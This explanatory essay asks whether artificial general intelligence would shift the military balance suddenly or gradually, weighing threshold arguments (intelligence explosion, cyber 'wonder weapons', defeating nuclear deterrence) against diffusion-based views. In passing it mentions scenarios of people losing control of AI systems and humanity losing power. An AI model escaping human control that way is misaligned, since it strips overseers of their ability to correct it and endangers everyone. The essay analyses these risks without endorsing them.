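# Would artificial general intelligence change military power suddenly or gradually?

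## What a threshold in military power would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Defence analysts and AI researchers disagree about whether its arrival would suddenly change the military balance between states, or whether AI would keep changing it gradually, as it already does. A government that expects a sudden change has reason to race to build AGI, or to fear a rival that builds it first. One that expects gradual change would do better to spend its money on training and reorganisation.

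A threshold, in this debate, is a level of AI capability beyond which military power changes suddenly and decisively. A change is sudden if it comes faster than rivals can respond, and decisive if it lets one state impose its will on all the others, including those with nuclear weapons. Either can happen without the other. A new radio jammer might give an army a sudden advantage that lasts only six weeks, and a country might build a decisive lead gradually over forty years. The day somebody builds AGI would be the most important date in military planning only if the change were both sudden and decisive.

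Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is a much higher bar than AGI. Military power is the ability to defeat, deter or coerce an opponent who is trying to resist. Resistance matters because opponents hide, copy, dig in and change their plans, and a state with very advanced technology may still be unable to defeat them.

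### Three ways to define AGI

Most people who write about AGI and war mean roughly the same thing by it. The research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) and let each author define the term. Most described a system that performs a general range of valuable or important tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. Deciding whether a particular system qualifies is harder. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2025) sort definitions into three kinds, based on a system's effect on the world, its inner workings or its behaviour in tests, and find a serious flaw in each.

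The best-known definition of AGI by its effects is OpenAI's from 2018, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), uses a similar definition that stresses measurable performance of tasks. Such definitions appeal to defence ministries, which care about effects. But whether a system outperforms people at their jobs depends on the world as well as the machine. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a medical researcher, whose job includes experiments on people. Society will not let an AI system run those freely, so the system cannot do the job, however capable it is. If AGI means AI that has already had its effect, nobody can recognise it in advance, and a general staff would learn that it had AGI only some time after reorganising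 around it.

Definitions based on inner workings require a system to understand cause and effect, plan, and learn new skills the way people do. Some philosophers also require subjective experience, which *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) sets aside because no test could settle whether a system has it. Even the milder conditions are hard to check from outside. Engineers have repeatedly built systems that pass behavioural tests meant to reveal humanlike internals, such as the Turing test of humanlike conversation, without having those internals. This kind of definition probably matters least for the military balance, because a missile lands in the same place whether or not the planning software understood anything.

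Test performance is the most common basis for defining AGI. The most developed example is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes a model of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test data, divides it into ten parts, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each part a tenth of the score. A system that reaches 100% is AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, though newer models have since replaced both. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Researchers call such an uneven profile "jagged".

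Hendrycks and colleagues caution that their score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion, and it excludes physical skills. A system could therefore reach 100% without immediately making any armed force stronger. But a system that scores 60% overall could matter a great deal in a war if it breaks into computer networks better than any person.

"Human-level" is also a vague standard. People differ widely in ability, and, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out, there is no agreed list of tasks or way of combining performance on them. Morris and colleagues addressed this in 2023 by grading systems on performance and separately classing them as narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the two-way split in 2025 and proposed five degrees of generality instead, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. When performance and generality are both graded, the moment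 at which AGI "arrives" depends on where somebody draws the line.

The choice of definition can move the forecast date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. People casually call both of these AGI, yet the dates are 69 years apart. Both dates now look outdated, and forecasts made by other methods had moved much earlier by the start of 2026. Sarma and colleagues also find that well-informed people still reach very different conclusions when they share a definition and look at the same data.

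### From a model to a political result

None of these definitions includes an enemy. Four links connect a capable model to a change in military power:

1. **Model capability:** what the AI system can do in tests or controlled use.
2. **Adoption:** the work by which one armed force fits the system into its equipment, training, organisation and plans.
3. **Mission success:** whether that force can now do a particular job, such as finding submarines or stopping missiles, against an opponent who is trying to prevent it.
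4. **Political result:** whether the opponent gives way, stays deterred, or loses what it was fighting for.

Sarma and colleagues similarly separate technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society at large. An account of war needs the additional link because an enemy is fighting back.

A jump can happen at any of the four without carrying over to the others. If a new model plans air operations far better than the last one, an air force still gains nothing until it can run the model on classified networks and its officers trust it. Adoption can jump without any improvement in the models, since a ministry can license existing software for every office at once. The Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a hub for generative AI tools, in December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. A launch like this can give a whole department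 access to a tool without necessarily improving its performance in the field.

Smooth progress can produce something close to a jump at the third link. Suppose ten missiles fly at an air base, and the defence has the same, independent chance of stopping each one. If that chance is 80%, the chance of stopping all ten is about 11%. At 90% it is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Even if the interception rate climbs steadily, going from 90% to 99% raises the chance of stopping all ten by more than twice as much as going from 80% to 90%. But the opponent can respond by firing more missiles, and against forty, the 99% defence stops every one only about two times in three.

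Political results can change before anything else in the chain does. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whatever its real state. In Kreps and colleagues, the editors worry that even if a disarming first strike with AGI is technically impossible, fear of one could still move a rival to a preventive attack, made now to stop an enemy from becoming stronger later. In that case the fourth link, political results, would have jumped with no change in the first three.

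The atomic bomb is the usual example of a sudden military change, and it did suddenly increase the destruction a single aircraft could cause. One aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, whereas the firebombing of Tokyo that March had used nearly 300 aircraft. Japan surrendered within days of the second bomb, though historians still argue over how much the bombs contributed and how much the Soviet declaration of war did. The arsenal grew slowly at first. By the US government's declassified count, it held two weapons at the end of 1945, nine a year later, 13 the year after that, and 170 in 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 even though the United States was still the only nuclear power. The bombers that Washington sent to Britain in response lacked the modifications they needed to carry atomic weapons. Doctrine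 took even longer to develop. American strategists spent much of the 1950s working out what a secure second strike required, that is, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an enemy's first strike. The first US submarine armed with nuclear ballistic missiles went on patrol only in 1960.

### Where the single threshold came from

The idea of AGI as one event with one military consequence began with an argument about only the first link in the chain. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better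 AI, which then does that research faster. The natural dividing line in Good's argument is the point where machines take over the design work from people and it begins to move at machine speed.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned that if the intelligence explosion took only days or weeks, the leading project would probably finish before the runner-up had started, since competitors are seldom that close together. The leader would then hold what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination. For a state, this means a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. This reasoning moves very quickly from the first link to the fourth, but it does offer a connection between them. A superintelligence would be good at strategy, invention and hacking, so it could do much of the work that armed forces otherwise do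 slowly for themselves. Bostrom also observed that the United States may have held a decisive advantage for a few years after 1945 and did not use it to rule the world.

People still compare AGI with the atomic bomb. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a working bomb was a good milestone for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built it. The explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded, and the effect on world politics was immediate. They think neither will be true of AGI. US officials have nevertheless used the comparison. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A year later the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, invoked the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings when launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, ExecutiveGov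 reported.

Defence writers who compare AGI to the atomic bomb have also adopted the idea of a race to get it first. The editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues note that several contributors describe a competition to reach an "undefined AGI-enabled weapon capability". RAND analysts use the term "wonder weapon" for a suddenly available AI-enabled capability that gives its first owner a decisive advantage. Physicists in 1939 could already say roughly what an atomic bomb would do and why, but nobody has yet specified the AGI weapon that appears in these strategic arguments. Such a weapon may still be possible, but it is hard to plan against without knowing what it would do.

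### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

A change in US government terminology has added to the confusion since September 2026. On 22 September, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later, he signed an executive order that told federal agencies to make the switch in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

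Trump's order, whose full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines "Super Intelligence" as anything that federal law already counts as artificial intelligence. That law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives people have set, so a film recommendation service would seem to qualify. Trump also gave the White House science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to enact, so the official definition may change.

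The Pentagon followed on 13 November by renaming its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office kept its programmes, contracts and mission, although its head, Cameron Stanley, spoke of ensuring "decisive military superiority across every domain" (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*), which sounds like the announcement of a threshold. The Marine Corps had already told its personnel that the rules on security, privacy and procurement did not change with the name. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, states that the new term does not mark a technological milestone.

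Usage of "AI" and "superintelligence" has not settled. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that federal agencies mix both terms, sometimes on one web page, and that California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX among those who have switched, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet still say "AI". Spelling gives some indication of which meaning is intended. The government writes two capitalised words and means AI in general, while researchers usually write one word and mean a hypothetical system beyond human ability. For example, when the US Navy asks for "Super Intelligence" concepts to lay out the equipment inside its next attack submarine,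 it is asking for AI design tools.

### Three expectations and four disputes

Analysts who hold the threshold view expect that crossing some level of AI capability would change the military balance suddenly and decisively. Those who hold the gradual view expect AI to change military power through continuing improvement and slow adoption, with no single decisive point. Those who hold the mission-by-mission view expect AI to bring sharp changes in particular military tasks at different times, with no general threshold.

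They disagree on four points, most of which correspond to specific links in the chain. The first is whether AI capability itself would rise suddenly, as Good's argument implies, or gradually. The second is how quickly armed forces can turn better AI into better fighting, and whether AI could do enough of that work to speed it up. The third is nuclear deterrence, the hardest case for the later links, because a state that cannot disarm a nuclear-armed rival cannot safely impose its will on it, whatever else its AI can do. The fourth is how many months or years a lead would last before others caught up, and whether the rivals, or even the leader, would recognise it in that time.

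## The case that AGI would bring a sudden, decisive advantage

The threshold view has supporters among AI researchers, technology executives and people who have worked in defence. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call it the "dominance doctrine" and piece it together from what its supporters have written. Most of them have superintelligence in mind and treat AGI as the stage just before it. Their argument has five premises:

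1. AI becomes able to do most research, starting with research on AI itself.
2. Progress then speeds up sharply.
3. The leading state turns this progress into new weapons, cyber capability and industrial output before others catch up.
4. The result overcomes every defence, including nuclear retaliation.
5. The leader can lock in its advantage.

The argument also assumes that the leader keeps control of its own AI. Amadori and colleagues observe that people who accept that progress would be rapid, but doubt that the leader would keep control, expect humanity to die out or permanently lose power instead.

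### Research that speeds itself up

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the full argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He starts with AI research because it can be done entirely at a computer, without a factory or laboratory. Researchers read papers, think up experiments, write code and interpret the results, so an AI system could do the whole job before anybody has built a useful robot.

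The chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* estimates how many automated researchers could be at work by 2027. It assumes that tens of millions of AI chips would together produce about a trillion tokens (fragments of words) an hour, and that a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. On those assumptions, the chips could match nearly 200 million people working day and night. The chapter halves this to 100 million to leave chips free for experiments. A leading AI company in 2024 had a few hundred people doing the same work.

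A million times as many researchers would not make progress a million times faster, because they would all be waiting for the same computers to run their experiments. Aschenbrenner considers this the most important bottleneck and claims only a tenfold speed-up. He estimates that human researchers had been making AI algorithms about three times more efficient each year. Ten years of such progress in one year would be a 100,000-fold gain, similar in size to the one between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. In his more cautious timetable, AI makes research 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026 or 2027, at least three times faster a year later, and at least ten times faster by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence then follows.

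*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reaches the same multiple with a simpler example. Dan Hendrycks also led the work on the test-based definition of AGI, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if all that labour made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take one year.

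In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argue more broadly that AI able to stand in for human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade, across all fields. Forethought estimates that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than twentyfold a year. Even if improvement slowed to half its rate, AI could come to contribute more to technology than all human researchers, and its contribution could then keep growing enormously.

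Aschenbrenner gives one reason why progress this fast might come in steps rather than smoothly. Training a frontier model takes months and a great deal of computing power, so a company might do only one or two large training runs in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Each new model would then combine many discoveries, so the available models could improve in a few big jumps even if research advanced steadily.

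Aschenbrenner compares AGI with the atomic bomb, and superintelligence with the hydrogen bomb, which came only seven years later and was about a thousand times as powerful. So the threshold that matters most to him comes after AGI, though perhaps less than a year after.

### From a research lead to a military one

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and it roughly matched the US-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery. He estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks and had 292 dead, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and had at least 20,000 dead.

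He then supposes that superintelligence would compress a century of military technology into less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead would be worth more than ten years of technology, so a state only two years ahead would have a decisive advantage like the coalition's.

Aschenbrenner also makes a bolder claim, that if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could ...". The Gulf War arithmetic is not enough to support this. At ten years of technological progress per year, a three-month lead amounts to two and a half years of technology, and armies routinely fight with bigger gaps than that. The claim depends instead on the possibility that, in those months, the leader might go from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability while its rival was still at human level. The first superintelligences might then be decisive even before the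 leader had deployed them widely. He suggests that they could shut down enemy forces by hacking, direct small drone swarms that threaten an opponent's leaders, or design new biological weapons.

A lead of months could be decisive only through something like hacking, because the industrial part of Aschenbrenner's argument takes longer. He expects robots to build factories that build more robots, with economic growth of 30% a year or more, and eventually millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. But he allows that robotics might delay this by a few years, while engineers solve the remaining problems, test the machines in the physical world and build the first ones by ordinary means. A rival three months behind in AI would reach the leader's original position long before the factories were running. By then, the leader would have to be even further ahead, or already have used its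 AI to hold the rival back.

Hacking is also RAND's main example. Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, used it in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. The testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, drew on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. Mitre asked what the US government would do if a leading AI company announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers "at the touch of a button", each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers.

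That workforce might produce a wonder weapon. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", in which a system exploits holes in an enemy's networks so well that its first attack leaves the enemy unable to hit back in cyberspace. The phrase adapts a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that destroys the enemy's whole arsenal before the enemy can launch it. Mitre's version would achieve less, since a country that can't retaliate by computer may still have its missiles.

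The number of programmers matters because skilled people are scarce. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) concludes that a shortage of experts is the main reason publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, and that AI could make cyberattacks strategically important mainly by removing this limit. If he is right, cyber operations could change quickly without any new kind of weapon, because a state could run many more of the operations that only its best people can run today.

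### Getting past nuclear weapons

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so the Gulf War cannot show that a technological lead would be decisive against China or Russia, which have them.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but nuclear deterrence would still hold. They suggest this could come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or much better drones. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance, leaving rivals at the state's mercy. They suggest this could come from sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and reveal submarines, AI that locates every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that stops any remaining retaliation.

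They do not claim to know which of these would work, and they expect that some superweapons are impossible to foresee. They describe superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation", so a state with sole possession of it would have many chances to find something decisive. This makes the argument harder to test, and also harder to refute, because showing that one proposed weapon would fail leaves all the others. For an AI-designed missile shield, they note a discouraging precedent in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, which failed to produce an impermeable shield despite heavy investment.

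Aschenbrenner is more confident, and thinks it likely that superintelligence would let a state destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before they could be used. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones would sneak up on missile launchers and sabotage them, and better interceptors would stop the remaining missiles. To show what missile defence can do, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders stopped about 99% of some 300 missiles and drones. Against 300 nuclear warheads, the same rate would let three through on average. He answers that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile, so this part of his case depends on the slower, industrial route.

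Theorists of an AGI race sometimes take the nuclear premise as their starting point. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares such a race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state should strike first only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the probability that the first strike succeeds, D is the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and I is a fixed cost. If the strike has a 90% chance of success and the fixed cost is negligible, the prize has to be worth at least a ninth of the damage. Doubling the damage doubles the prize required, which is how the threat of retaliation deters an attack. For the AGI race, the paper assumes that the winner dominates the loser in every domain and that the loser has no credible second strike. Under these assumptions, waiting makes nobody safer, and the size of the possible disaster no longer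 affects the decision. The model shows how much the decision to strike depends on whether the loser can retaliate with nuclear weapons, but it offers no evidence that AGI could remove that ability.

### Keeping the lead

A decisive lead might still be temporary. Supporters of the threshold view have two reasons for thinking that it could last.

The first argument is that AI would speed up its own development. Amadori and colleagues describe the expectation that once AI does the research, any gap between the leader and the others can only grow. But the relative gap widens only while the growth rate of capability keeps rising, and it narrows if that rate falls. If capability doubles every six months, a leader who is six months ahead stays twice as capable as its rival. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable.

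The second reason is that a state with a decisive advantage could use threats or force to shut down every other AI programme, leaving nobody to catch up. This would not require endless acceleration, because the state would need its advantage only until it had done this. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a gentler outcome in which democracies turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage. He calls it an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

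Lock-in can also mean that a ruler becomes impossible to remove at home. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator with robot soldiers and police who always obey, and AI that checks every citizen for signs of dissent. Such a dictator would not have to worry, as past dictators did, that troops might refuse an order or that the people might revolt. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn of an "unshakable totalitarian regime". But a government that is unshakable at home might still be unable to defeat anyone abroad, so this kind of lock-in does not establish lasting military dominance.

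### What each version needs

Someone can expect AGI to give its first owner a large military advantage without accepting all five premises. Mitre's wonder weapon requires AI that is extremely good at hacking and an owner who uses it before the other side has fixed its networks or built the same thing, but it doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a way around nuclear retaliation.

RAND also presents the wonder weapon as one of five problems. The other four in Mitre's testimony are shifts in the balance of power as countries adopt AGI, non-experts using it to develop dangerous weapons, AI systems that act as independent agents, and instability as states compete for the lead. On the balance of power, Mitre says the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than getting it first, which counts against the threshold view. He does not predict which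 of the five problems will occur. He considers AGI plausible but says its pace and consequences are uncertain and hotly debated. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* likewise states that nobody can know AI's exact trajectory with certainty. Mitre still recommends that the government plan for AGI, look for possible routes to a wonder weapon, and prepare plans in case China gets ahead or people lose control of an AI system.

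In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024), who oppose a race to superintelligence, set out the clearest conditions for a decisive advantage. They argue that military advantage is relative, so if superintelligence improved a country's forces gradually, other countries could build their own and stay roughly level. The first developer would therefore gain a decisive military advantage only if superintelligence brought "an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability". It would also have to undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. And because rivals could interfere if they could tell early on that a project would lead to such an advantage, the shift would have to be as immediate and dramatic as the one Katzke and Futerman associate with nuclear weapons.

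Katzke and Futerman chose to analyze superintelligence because the case that AGI would bring a decisive advantage is weaker. With AGI, the advantage might go to the country that spread it best through its economy, even if another country built it first. They assume for the sake of argument that their conditions will be met, to show that a race would be extremely dangerous even if its advocates were right about what the winner would gain.

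| Version of the argument | AI does most research | Sharp acceleration | Leader acts before others catch up | Overcomes nuclear retaliation | Lasting lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Raises the stakes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, strategic monopoly | Main route | Enough to outpace rivals | Needed | Needed | Possible result |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, subnuclear dominance | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
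| Katzke and Futerman, conditions for decisive advantage | Not needed | Needed, as a military leap | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Mitre, wonder weapon | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |

Every version of the argument depends on the leader acting before others catch up, so evidence that armed forces are slow to use new technology, or that rivals copy it quickly, would count against all of them. Evidence about submarines and missile defence would not affect the arguments about a wonder weapon or subnuclear dominance.

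### Military writers on AGI

Some of the strongest language comes from people close to the armed forces. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, said in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025) that AGI could mean "decisive and potentially permanent strategic advantage". *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University article, expects AGI within a decade and calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy", one that takes seriously the possibility that a technology could end the world as we know it. But the article also warns that the winner would still face existential risks, and Beall concluded that the United States could not win an AGI race with China, only survive one.

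Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University made this case in "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", published on 21 January 2025 in the *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army. Hu had been the chief designer of the Chinese military's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Rong and Hu argued that AGI would be entirely different from AI that merely improves existing weapons, above all because it would speed up science and technology in general. They were answering the common opinion that AI does no more than improve weapons and may turn out to be as overrated as cyberwarfare was. They thought AGI would favour the attacker so much that the best defence would be to strike first, and they wanted their readers to learn how to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary's AGI.

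Rong and Hu accepted the threshold argument's research premise and shared its fear of sudden attack, but they did not expect one country to keep AGI to itself. They thought AGI weapons would spread easily because they would be simple to use, and that war would remain a way of forcing an enemy to submit. They also doubted that AGI could ever grasp the practical side of war, which fits poorly with the idea that it would make every existing army obsolete.

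Translation makes it hard to say how widely Chinese officials share this view. The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a Chinese plan that promotes it may be about putting ordinary AI tools into factories and offices. Rong and Hu wrote the Chinese term once and then switched to the English letters "AGI", which strongly suggests that they meant human-level AI. The editor's afterword to their article used the ambiguous term again. Chinese military writing on AI over the following year or so mostly dealt with practical matters such as buying AI systems and connecting them to command networks. The article is therefore better evidence that Chinese strategists have considered the idea than that their government has adopted it.

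### Why earlier technologies might be a poor guide

If past technologies spread slowly because skilled people and good ideas were scarce, AGI might spread much faster because it could supply both. The obvious objection is that electricity, engines and computers all took decades to change how armies fought, and the countries that invented them did not always benefit most. But none of those technologies could do research or organise its own use. With electric motors, for example, people had to discover by trial and error what they were good for, redesign factories around them and train others to use them. A sufficiently capable AI could suggest its own uses, design the equipment, write the software that connects it to older systems and teach the soldiers.

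This reply is stronger because AI can be copied. Aschenbrenner points out in *From AGI to Superintelligence* that a company would need years to train 100 million human researchers, but could teach one AI and then copy it. The same would presumably apply to an AI staff officer or maintenance planner. He accepts that regulation and public resistance would slow AI down in much of the economy, but he thinks competition between states might force governments to remove those barriers for military production.

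The reply is most convincing for work that consists of thinking and writing code, and weaker for work that requires digging a mine, test-firing a missile or waiting for a shipyard. It also depends on generals and ministers letting an AI reorganise their forces. Officers who would lose their posts could block even an excellent AI plan for merging two commands.

Supporters of the threshold view also draw on history, especially the Spanish conquest of the Americas. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a country with superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Aschenbrenner adds that Cortés had only about 500 Spaniards, and credits their success to better technology and to strategic and diplomatic cunning. Smallpox and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies were also major causes of the Spanish victory. The conquest shows that a small force can bring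 down a large empire, but it is poor evidence that technology alone can do it.

### The disputed premises

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report objections to almost every step of the argument. AI is already important in AI engineering, and they think this may be the early stage of the feedback that Good described. It is still disputed whether that feedback would sharply accelerate progress or soon run into diminishing returns. The political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre object to the step from research to weapons, arguing that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement, production and integration into practice. Fearon also argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

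Supporters of the last premise recognise that theft could undermine it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, hold that with current cybersecurity, AI developers cannot prevent other states from stealing their models. A state that stole one would get the automated researcher and could start its own intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China could easily infiltrate American AI companies, steal the key algorithms or the finished AGI, and perhaps reach superintelligence first if it was willing to be less careful. He uses this to argue for much tighter security. Without it, his account gives the United States little reason to count on a lasting lead.

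## The case that military power would change gradually

A country that built AGI first and prevented its theft would still have to put it to use. People who hold the gradual view think this would take so long that the date of invention would hardly matter. Few of them think AI is overrated. They often compare it to electricity, which profoundly changed factories, armies and navies, but took half a century or more to do so.

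Researchers have argued for gradual change on different grounds. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument on how technologies spread through an economy. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who study technology and international politics, looked at how electricity affected armed forces. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, examines what an armed force needs before it can adopt a new way of fighting. An objection to one of these arguments may not apply to the others. Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz about whether slow change would narrow the gap between strong and weak states.

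### Why AGI would not resemble the bomb

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect AGI to be harder to recognise than the atomic bomb and slower to have effects. They illustrate the first point with an imaginary model that can find any page on the web and run any program it downloads. It could play superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine, and it would meet several definitions of AGI. But it could not learn a new skill from experience unless its makers retrained it, and they expect it would fail badly at many real jobs. Some observers would call it AGI and others would see a modest improvement, which is roughly what happened when OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025. A defence ministry waiting for an event as clear as the first nuclear test would find people still disagreeing about whether a model counted as AGI.

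*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI has to spread through an economy before it changes much, so its effects would not be immediate. AI methods, the products companies build on them, and people's use of those products advance at different speeds, and each has its own limits. A laboratory can improve a model without making a dependable product, and customers who buy the product still have to train staff, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread in this way.

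Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish an AI system's capability, which is how well it solves the tasks people set it, from its power, which is how much it can change the world around it. They point out that Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" includes both the capability to prove unsolved theorems and the power to order materials and direct experiments, which people would have to grant. They use this distinction to argue that people can stay in control of AI.

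Kapoor and Narayanan expect commercial incentives and regulation to stop companies from giving AI too much power. But these safeguards are weaker in war, because a government that fears defeat has a strong reason to give AI that power and could do so within hours.

If AI spreads as slowly as Kapoor and Narayanan think, a short lead gives a country little advantage. If AI takes 30 years to spread through a country's economy and armed forces, a six-month lead is less than 2% of that time. But if AI makes research ten times faster, as Aschenbrenner assumes, the same lead amounts to five years of progress at the earlier pace. Kapoor and Narayanan think it matters more which country uses AI more effectively. In 2025 they judged that America's advantage over China lay more in cloud computing, digitised businesses and trained workers than in the models themselves.

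Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge one way they could be badly wrong, which is that recursive self-improvement might turn out to be possible and bring some sudden effects, even if wider diffusion stayed slow. They want early-warning systems for recursive self-improvement, and note that either it or AGI could arrive without the other. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they go further and accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does come to improve itself.

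By November 2026 they were giving this possibility much more attention. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation whose agenda begins with measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. The paper charts opinions about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and its effects. Those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle are high on the first and low on the second, and those who want AI to fit existing institutions are the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the quadrant that is high on both, which they find underpopulated. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they expect the timing of its effects to be determined by how fast people and organisations change.

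Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years, so they ask how regulators could speed up the trials. Armed forces might also find ways to speed up testing, so the gradual view does not imply a fixed timetable. A ministry that found a quicker way to test new weapons safely would benefit sooner than a rival with the same AI models.

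Kapoor and colleagues also report a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, where it has improved rapidly, and on open-ended tasks. When they asked frontier systems to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, and the gap they found in 2026 may not last. If it lasts, it matters for war, because generals cannot check a campaign plan against a known right answer before the fighting starts.

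### What electricity did to armed forces

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately left military AI out of *AGI is not a milestone*, so their argument needs a link between economic diffusion and war. Ding and Dafoe (2021) supply one in *Engines of Power*. They start with the economists' idea of a general-purpose technology, which keeps improving, has many uses, and depends on other inventions and changes to produce its benefits.

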